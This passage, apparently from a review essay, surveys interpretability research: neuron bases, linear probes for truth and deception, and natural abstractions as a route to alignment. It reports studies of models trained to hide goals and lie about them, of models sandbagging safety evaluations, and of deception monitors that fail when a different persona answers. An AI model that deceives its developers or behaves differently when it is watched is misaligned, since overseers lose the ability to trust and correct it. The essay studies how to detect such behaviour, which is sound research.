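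Anthropic's programme for outside researchers produced a third line of evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The two inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, which complicates any attempt to delete a fact, though the neurons involved are generally related to it.

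None of this shows that superposition is absent from language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one of several possible explanations for a neuron that fires for unrelated things. A network could store its features at right angles to one another and still have such neurons, if the features didn't line up with the neurons. A network could also have superposition without such neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, researchers who study neurons avoid the problem that autoencoders were built to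 solve, but those who work with the residual stream still face it.

The practical results so far are useful but fall well short of a guarantee. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples. These neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models. In models that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about hacking, most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

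Evidence from unusual inputs would bring neurons closer to the original plan, because a neuron whose description is right on ordinary text may do something else on a prompt where the model has a reason to deceive. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests of Goodfire's descriptions on nonsense text, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that claims about safety would require an account of the network that holds for all its normal inputs and for abnormal ones too.

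## One direction for truth or deception

To tell whether a model is deceiving people, a developer may not need a list of everything the model represents. One direction would be enough if it always marked deception. Some researchers hope that such a direction exists and that they can find it from simple examples, such as a model following an instruction to lie about which country a city is in. A linear probe trained on these examples would then also catch deceptions that nobody can stage. People worry most about a highly capable model that hides its goals from its developers, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers have no real examples of one.

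This argument makes three claims. The first is that a direction, meaning a weighted sum of activations, can separate lies from honest answers in the training examples. The second is that the same direction still works when the topic, the format and the motive for lying change. The third is that the model uses this direction when it acts, so its correlation with lying is not a coincidence. Each claim could be true without the next, because a probe can classify its training examples perfectly and fail on new ones, or succeed on new ones by detecting something that merely tends to accompany lies.

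The claim also depends on what the direction is supposed to mark. Researchers have built probes for the truth of a statement, for lies (statements the model itself takes to be false) and for the intention to deceive. A model that repeats a common misconception says something false without lying. An actor says false things on stage without deceiving anyone, and a press officer can deceive people with carefully chosen truths. Success with one kind of probe therefore does not guarantee success with the others.

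Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A score well below 0.5 means the probe more often ranks the honest answer as more suspicious.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find a truth direction without labels. It looks for a direction along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get opposite scores. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements instead. They averaged the activations for true statements and those for false ones, then took the difference between the two averages. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the resulting probes could transfer across some factual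 domains.

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a much smaller change, negation, broke an earlier set of truth probes. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), those probes misclassified negated versions of the statements in their own training data. To explain this, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions and that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes them up.

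A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an activation records whether a statement is true, and the second depends on both its truth and whether it contains "not".

| Statement | Activation | Score from a probe trained on plain statements | Score from a probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
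| Paris is not in Spain. (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Both entries separate true from false among the plain statements, so subtracting the average of the false ones from the average of the true ones gives the weights (1, 2), up to scale. These weights misclassify both negated statements. If the training data include all four statements, the second entry averages out, and the resulting weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. The general truth direction exists in both cases, but the plain statements alone are not enough to identify it.

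### From false statements to strategic deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, used the same factual statement as its response under both instructions, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe therefore transferred to situations quite different from its training examples, which were one-line facts.

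In the original results, the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent. Such probes also often flag fiction and innocent role-play, so they may partly detect whether a reply is invented or recalled.

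The test scenarios may not contain deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, give three reasons to doubt the labels that mark a model's behaviour as deceptive. One is that some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a strategy. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it doesn't reason about their beliefs as a poker player reasons about an opponent's. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

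Role-play causes a different problem. In one widely used test, the model plays a guard at a secret facility who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, which suggests that it took the prompt for a writing exercise. The insider-trading test also assigns the model a character. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been honest.

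A probe trained on simple or staged lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that nobody can check it without trusted examples of strategic deception. They also doubt that all deception leaves the same trace inside a model, and by default they expect the reflex-like kinds to depend on separate, special-purpose mechanisms. If so, no single direction represents all deception, though one could still represent the strategic kind.

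### Whether a direction carries over

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies from Gemma 2 9B. The probe with Goldowsky-Dill's instructions averaged 0.689, and the probe that did best on a validation sample averaged 0.721. They also trained probes for particular types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each collection gave 0.797, but this is an upper bound because they chose the probes after seeing the results. In a separate comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores.

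They also trained a probe on part of each collection and tested it on the rest, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Quirks of each collection may explain some of that. Even so, the results show that a probe can easily detect deception from the activations once it has been trained on the right kind of example, and that the difficulty is getting it to work on other kinds.

A model can have a general direction for deception that probes miss because their training sets are too narrow, as in the table about Paris. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found such a case in Llama 3.3 70B, reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but all of them scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic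 lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on every kind of example together, including the sycophantic ones, did well on all of them.

This supports a claim only about the kinds of lie that the researchers included. To find the general direction, they needed examples of each kind, and no examples exist of deception that nobody can stage. The same problem limits their most striking result. They could predict almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) how well a probe would transfer to a new kind of lie. They did this by measuring the angle between the probe's direction and that of a second probe trained on the new kind, giving more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot. This explains past failures well, but training the second probe requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so they cannot use the method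 to predict whether a probe will work where no examples exist.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant also changes how the model represents truth. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Some changes affect probes less. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Within one family of models, probes moved between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game scored 0.873 on average. Changing the language may do so little harm because it doesn't change the reason for lying.

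A direction can reverse its meaning within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. To make the probe more robust, they added examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant makes spiritual claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The probe still worked for general questions, but it scored false answers higher than true ones for questions about the conversation's subject.

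When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two AI characters about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect. They think the model's representations shift to fit the role it is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly reports that probes for truth, lies and deception often fail when a model plays a character whose views contradict the facts.

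They tried only a few conversations, and in the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, the scores hardly changed. The method of Burns and colleagues did worse than the labelled probe. After a long conversation, the directions it found were often worse than chance even on general questions. So a high factuality score from a probe may mean only that the answer is right for the character the model is playing. The DeepMind team's worry about changed beliefs also makes it hard to say whether a false answer of this kind is a lie.

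### The same words, honest and dishonest

On most tests, a probe can score well by detecting wording. If nearly all the lies in a test are denials, for example, it can do well by detecting denials. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, looked for this problem in a test where a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although the test's makers had shown that it does. They obtained directions by comparing a model's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. One direction, built from characters who hide or admit what they know, flagged 88 per cent of the lies told by Llama 3.3 70B, but also 95 per cent of the honest denials.

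They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. About one in 40 of 1,000 randomly drawn directions scored above 0.733, so the role-play scores could be luck. A different direction, found by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, reached 0.793. It also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. None of the detectors they compared at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

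All these models lied because of something in the prompt. A model trained to hide something could be different inside, so Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models. One of them assumes that every user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew its answer was false.

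Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. When they prompted 31 open models to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the median for a Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. For a new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that show up in the reasoning, which inflated its score.

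Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all of them cases where the falsehood is clear from the transcript itself. They trained larger probes that combine several layers and many words at once, on models as big as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying, so the text could not help tell them apart. The best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probes also recognised false statements about Chinese politics by models developed in China, with scores of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They usually did better than text-reading monitors at detecting when an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task.

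Seven of their eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues. The median AUROC over the eight was 0.908. The earlier team's own probe had scored 0.75 on that team's models, though the two tests differed in their details. These results are good evidence that a lie can often be detected from a model's activations when it can't be detected from its words. They are weaker evidence for a single direction, because the probes that did best are not linear. Those probes consistently beat the linear ones when a hint had pushed a model away from the answer it believed, but on the political questions the linear probes did about as well as the rest. A much simpler check is to ask the model about the lie and compare how strongly it leans towards admitting or denying it. On the models with hidden goals, this check matched the best probe's median.

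One failure resembles the pattern in the conversations about chakras. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. Their probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. It flagged only 2 per cent of the model's denials when free-tier users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the free-tier character may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classified the character's denials as sincere, but it would not have revealed the goal to a developer who tested only the free tier.

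### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can be useful even if the model never uses the direction it reads, because that direction only has to correlate with what the probe is meant to detect. But adding a direction to a model's activations can make the model more honest only if the model responds to that direction. The direction that steers a model may differ from the one a probe reads. According to Veitch's talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the two coincide only if angles are measured in a suitable way.

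Ying and colleagues tested whether their truth directions affect a smaller Llama model's answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers slightly more, on average. Steering along the general direction, which detects truth most widely, made it favour them slightly less. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions, which suits the specific directions. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific directions that the model uses separately.

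Steering is often unreliable even for simpler behaviours. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The usual method takes pairs of examples that do and don't show a behaviour, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and averages the differences. Suppose three pairs give differences of (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (2, −2). Their average is (1, 0), but the middle difference points partly the opposite way, so steering may push in the wrong direction for inputs like that one. Braun found that steering worked more reliably when the differences agreed with one another, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average direction. A developer can check both before relying on a direction. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single line poorly approximates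 how the model represents the behaviour.

The effect of a direction can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding one direction normally made Gemma 3 more likely to answer yes, but made it more likely to answer no after the conversation about chakras. The direction worked as usual after a conversation about consciousness, so a successful test in one long conversation does not show what will happen in another.

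Even when steering works, the direction may not represent the concept it is named after. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, abstract on the ICML 2026 site) compares steering directions for 950 concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder assigns to those concepts. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The directions with the largest effects on behaviour were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Steering may work by some route other than the concept. The mismatch may also come from the autoencoder, since autoencoders have missed concepts that ordinary probes can detect.

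Al Zami and colleagues tested a model in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unwelcome fact. Adding one of their role-play directions cut its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. The model also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, and the researchers think the direction may act through the characters' style of speaking, so it may not be a direction for deception itself.

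### One deceptive reply in 10,000

Suppose that a probe does transfer, and catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies with false alarms on only 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose also that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. A million replies then include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest replies, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged reply is deceptive is

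$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094,$$

which is less than 1 per cent. Nobody could reasonably accuse a model of deception, or withdraw it from use, because of one such alarm. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500.

The probe is still a good filter for deciding which replies to review. A reviewer who reads replies at random finds one deceptive reply in every 10,000, while a reviewer who reads only flagged replies finds one in about 106. If the probe gives a score as well as an alarm, the reviewer can begin with the highest scores. The reviewer can also pass flagged replies to a slower check that uses more resources. Filtering this way requires a catch rate that holds for the kinds of deception that occur in use, but it doesn't require a universal direction.

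A catch rate of 95 per cent is optimistic, even for a probe with a high AUROC. In tests on AI agents working under pressure, *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones that would produce too many false alarms to review, while a monitoring system has to use a strict one. With a catch rate of 18.9 per cent, the probe in the example would raise 19 genuine alarms among the same 10,000 false ones.

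The replies that the probe does not flag are harder to interpret. In the example, only 5 of the nearly 990,000 unflagged replies are deceptive, or about one in 200,000. That rate is low mostly because the example assumes that deception is rare, and partly because the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies. Researchers can measure that 95 per cent only on kinds of deception they already have examples of. A model with one settled reason to deceive would not spread its lies evenly over the kinds that the probe catches and the kinds that it misses. If all its lies were of a kind that the probe misses, the probe would flag none of them, however many there were.

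Cooney and colleagues call these two uses a weak hope and a strong hope. Under the weak hope, lie detectors are one of several tools for auditing a model, and a moderate signal is enough. Under the strong hope, they support confident statements about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95 per cent chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. Such statements could then be used as evidence that the model is safe. In June 2026, they judged the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach. The FAR.AI results make the weak hope considerably more than plausible. They do not establish the strong hope because, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge, a probe may find nothing if a model's harmful behaviour belongs to one persona and a different persona is answering.

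## Natural abstractions and aiming an AI at a human concept

A lie detector can at best warn developers that an AI's goals may be wrong. Some alignment researchers hope to find the AI's internal concept that matches what people value, or at least what the user intends, and make it the AI's goal. This can work only if the AI has such a concept. The main argument that it will have one is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

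An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. Someone who wants to predict what a computer will do can ignore the electrons in its chips and keep track of voltages, or just of ones and zeros. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures whatever is relevant far away from it.
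- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The reason to expect convergence is that noise destroys most information before it travels far. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because those movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. Another animal or a robot in the same room would have the same information available, and would save effort by using the same summary of the cat.

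In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth applies the hypothesis to "most human concepts", so it can be true even if human values are among the exceptions.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) identified further claims within these three in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work. One is that the useful concepts are roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track a mixture of a spinning gear's speed and temperature, such as 0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature. If every mixture were as useful as the separate quantities, two minds would have no reason to settle on the same concepts. Another claim is that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural concept once it becomes relevant. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they learn it after a few examples.

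### Natural latents

The mathematical version of the hypothesis concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and call a latent variable $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

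This means that for someone who already knows $\Lambda$, one part of the world gives no further information about the other. The second is redundancy:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

This means either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately. The approximate form of redundancy is $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$, where $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing part $X_i$, measured in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty).

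For example, suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and split the flips in half. If every bias is equally likely, we initially expect 250 heads in the second half. After seeing 310 heads in the first half, we expect about 310 in the second, so the halves share information. But if we already knew that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, we would expect 300 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation, because it accounts for everything the halves share. It also satisfies approximate redundancy, because either half gives a good estimate of the bias, with a typical error of about two percentage points.

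Some properties of the coin are easier to recover than its exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips and ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, because it is in doubt only when the coin is nearly fair. Their standard physical example is a gas in a closed container. We can measure nearly the same temperature in any visible chunk, and once we know the temperature, observing the molecules in one chunk lets us learn almost nothing more about those in a distant chunk.

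Their main theorem concerns two minds, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Bob's variable must satisfy mediation but is otherwise unrestricted. If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable determines it.

The proof for the exact case starts by fixing a value of Bob's variable. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent. Alice can compute her variable from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

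Conversely, natural latents are the only variables Alice can choose that Bob's variable is certain to determine. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his variable, because once $X_1$ is known, it gives no further information about $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. Alice must therefore be able to compute her variable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee covers every possible Bob, so it has the universal form that a safety guarantee needs, but it is fairly weak. Bob's variable could be just a record of the first 500 flips. The record determines the estimated bias, but Bob may never have calculated it, and an inspector who looked inside his mind would find no number for it. Chan and colleagues had made the general point in 2023 that information theory ignores how a mind encodes information, so it treats a message and an unbreakable encryption of it as equivalent.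 For an AI to be easier to align, the translation has to be easy to carry out, not just possible in principle.

They also showed that the result depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1. If we describe them by their two positions, we can tell which side they are on from either position, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, we can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide up the world.

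The 2025 theorem does answer another of the review's complaints. Earlier theorems applied only at infinite distance, but most concepts matter at limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem covers ordinary finite systems and bounds the error.

Redundancy is still a strong requirement, because often we can only estimate a latent variable. Cold air may both fog a mirror and give someone goose pimples. Suppose that once we have seen either one, the other adds almost nothing to what we know about the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is natural only in a looser, "stochastic" sense. But there may be a coarser variable that both reveal, such as whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror.

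In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that a coarser variable of this kind always exists, with a comparable error. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found that one step could add unlimited error (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). They still thought the claim was true. In the small cases they tested, the best coarse variable had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

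A new proof followed in August 2026, written with the help of language models and checked by the proof-verification program Lean. It first showed that the error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and others have since reduced that bound to 96. Under the original bound, an error of 0.001 bits could grow to almost 1.8 bits, which is more than the uncertainty of a coin flip. The new bound limits it to less than 0.1 bits.

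### Two plans for using a shared concept

Wentworth has proposed two ways natural abstractions could help align an AI. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he describes how alignment might happen without any special technique. Developers first train a network to predict a large amount of data. The network learns a concept of human values, because values help predict what people do, and it stores the concept in a simple form, perhaps as one direction in its activations. The developers then train the network further on people's judgements of its behaviour.

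Those judgements are only a proxy for what people value. People make mistakes and can be fooled, so a system that models the judging process perfectly will learn to please the judges. Wentworth hopes that the system will already have a concept of human values, and that using it will be easier than building a detailed model of the judges. The data would have to be good enough for the system to identify human values but too noisy for it to learn exactly how the judges go wrong. He admits that such data may not exist.

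He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and about a 10 per cent chance that the whole path would work. Even if the AI were certain to have the concept, he gave the remaining steps only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what people want.

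The second plan relies on interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for the chosen goal and the process it uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to search for plans that achieve the goal. If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, in which an AI trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. Researchers would still have to choose the right goal.

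Wentworth expects some goals to be easier to express in an AI's concepts than others, and guesses that "user intention" is a better prospect than "human values". He doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. *Convergence of abstractions*, by Dovetail, a research group that studies abstractions, proposes building a fairly simple optimiser around an AI's representation of human values. It calls this "far from a sufficient plan" and suggests it as one stage of a longer process.

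### What the plans take for granted

Both plans need four things to be true:

1. The AI has an internal concept that matches the human one.
2. The developers, or the training process, can pick it out from similar concepts.
3. It becomes the AI's goal.
4. It still matches the human concept when a capable AI optimises for it.

Retargeting also needs the AI to contain a search process that researchers can separate from its current goal.

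The natural abstraction hypothesis directly supports only the claim that the AI has the concept. It may also help researchers pick the concept out, because they would know what sort of thing to look for. But it gives no reason to think that the concept will become the AI's goal. For example, two chess opponents share nearly all their concepts. Both understand what makes White's king safe, and Black uses that understanding to attack it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use, but sharing those concepts doesn't give AlphaZero the same goal as its opponent.

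A system that understands people well may be more dangerous if its goals are bad, because it can predict what will persuade people or make them suspicious. So shared concepts help alignment mainly by giving developers a target, and developers still need a way to aim the system at it.

Whether a concept survives optimisation is a separate problem. Suppose that an AI's concept of a good plan matches ours except for one plan in 100,000, which is terrible but which the AI ranks above every good plan. If it chooses the best of ten random plans, the chance that it picks a terrible one is about 0.01 per cent. If it chooses the best of a million, the chance is

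$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.99995.$$

An AI's concept might match the human one 99.999 per cent of the time. That approximate convergence is enough if the AI only has to recognise good plans. But if it searches very widely for the best plan, the match has to hold for nearly every plan it might consider, which is close to the strong reading. Tests on ordinary cases would not show whether the match is that close.

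Commenters on the retargeting proposal argued mainly about the search process. One critic said that searching through plans is slow, and that training favours shortcuts specific to the goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches through moves but relies on rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win. If we changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless, so the search would no longer be good at reaching its goal.

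Wentworth replied that people seem to have a search process that can take on new goals. His example was a man whose job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and ship books abroad by Christmas. He also argued that many rules of thumb carry over between goals. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever it is. The critic who had worried about shortcuts accepted that an AI could be built this way but still expected real systems to be more specialised. The convergence of concepts doesn't settle their disagreement, because two systems can share every concept and still choose actions differently.

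### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, is far more pessimistic about alignment than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would lead him to Yudkowsky's conclusions. His best guess was that he would have to reject the natural abstraction hypothesis, as he thinks Yudkowsky does. He quotes Yudkowsky's earlier description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

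If the hypothesis fails badly enough, people cannot faithfully translate their concepts into the AI's. They can't give it human values as a goal, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it has no accurate version of what the instructions mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that concept but takes fewer resources. Interpretability would find only rough correlations. In that world, Wentworth considers a 99 per cent chance of doom "entirely reasonable". If the hypothesis basically holds, all these approaches become possible. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

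On Wentworth's account, disaster is nearly guaranteed if natural abstraction fails, while developers only have a chance if it holds. Even a small probability of failure therefore matters a great deal. If there is a 15 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is right, and a 99 per cent chance of disaster in that case, this possibility alone adds about 15 percentage points to the total risk.

But in his reply to the post, Yudkowsky expects the hypothesis to hold better for some concepts than for others, while the argument assumes that it either holds or fails. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences between human and AI concepts when they concern possible actions, and the largest for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on how much effort a human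 needs. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead sort problems by which of several methods works on them. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

Someone who accepts the "most" reading can therefore still agree with Yudkowsky about values. People and AIs could share most concepts, such as electrons, trees and chairs, but not the few that matter most for alignment. Wentworth's pessimistic scenario, in which no human concept translates, is also stronger than his argument needs. His argument would still hold if only the concepts that could serve as a safe goal failed to translate.

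Yudkowsky added that more of the disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal, even one it can represent. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. So although they differ about how alien an AI's concepts will be, they agree that having human concepts would not be enough to give an AI human goals.

### From "tree" to "human values"

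In 2020 Wentworth used trees to argue that human values might be a natural abstraction. Some networks trained to model images have a single neuron or direction for trees, though nobody trained them to detect trees. The biology of a tree is messy, but the concept of a tree still summarises what one tree has in common with distant ones. So the messiness of human values is no reason to think that an AI won't have a simple concept of them.

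That answers one objection, but it doesn't show that values resemble trees in other respects. Wentworth himself noted that a tree is an object, whereas values are a property of an object, more like a tree's branching pattern. He thought "human" was obviously a natural abstraction. To conclude that "human values" is one too, he had to assume that the information in the concept "human" divides into parts and that values are one of them. Much of his uncertainty was about this step.

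The two conditions for a natural latent show why the step is difficult. Suppose that $X_1$ is everything a person says and does in odd-numbered years and $X_2$ is everything they say and do in even-numbered years. The person's values affect both, but so do their language, habits, memories and characteristic mistakes. The mediation condition requires a natural latent to account for everything the two halves share, so it describes the whole person. If their values show up clearly enough in each half, the natural latent determines them, but it also determines many other things about the person, and the theorem gives no way to pick out the values. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once but not its separate parts.

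There is still good reason to expect an advanced AI to learn a great deal about human values, because it has to predict people. One reader of Wentworth's 2024 post compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics exam, which is easier for someone who knows the right answers. Similarly, an AI that knows what people are trying to achieve can better predict what they will do, including their mistakes.

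An AI could learn several concepts of what humans want, because each helps to predict something. What people say they value often differs from what they choose, and both may differ from what they would want after careful thought. Training an AI on people's ratings also encourages it to learn what the raters reward. These concepts agree in most everyday situations, so researchers who find a direction labelled "what humans want" may be unable to tell which one they have found. A developer who aimed an AI at the raters' approval by mistake would make the error that *Alignment By Default* was meant to avoid. This is much less of a problem for "tree", because people can check the borderline cases and little depends on them.

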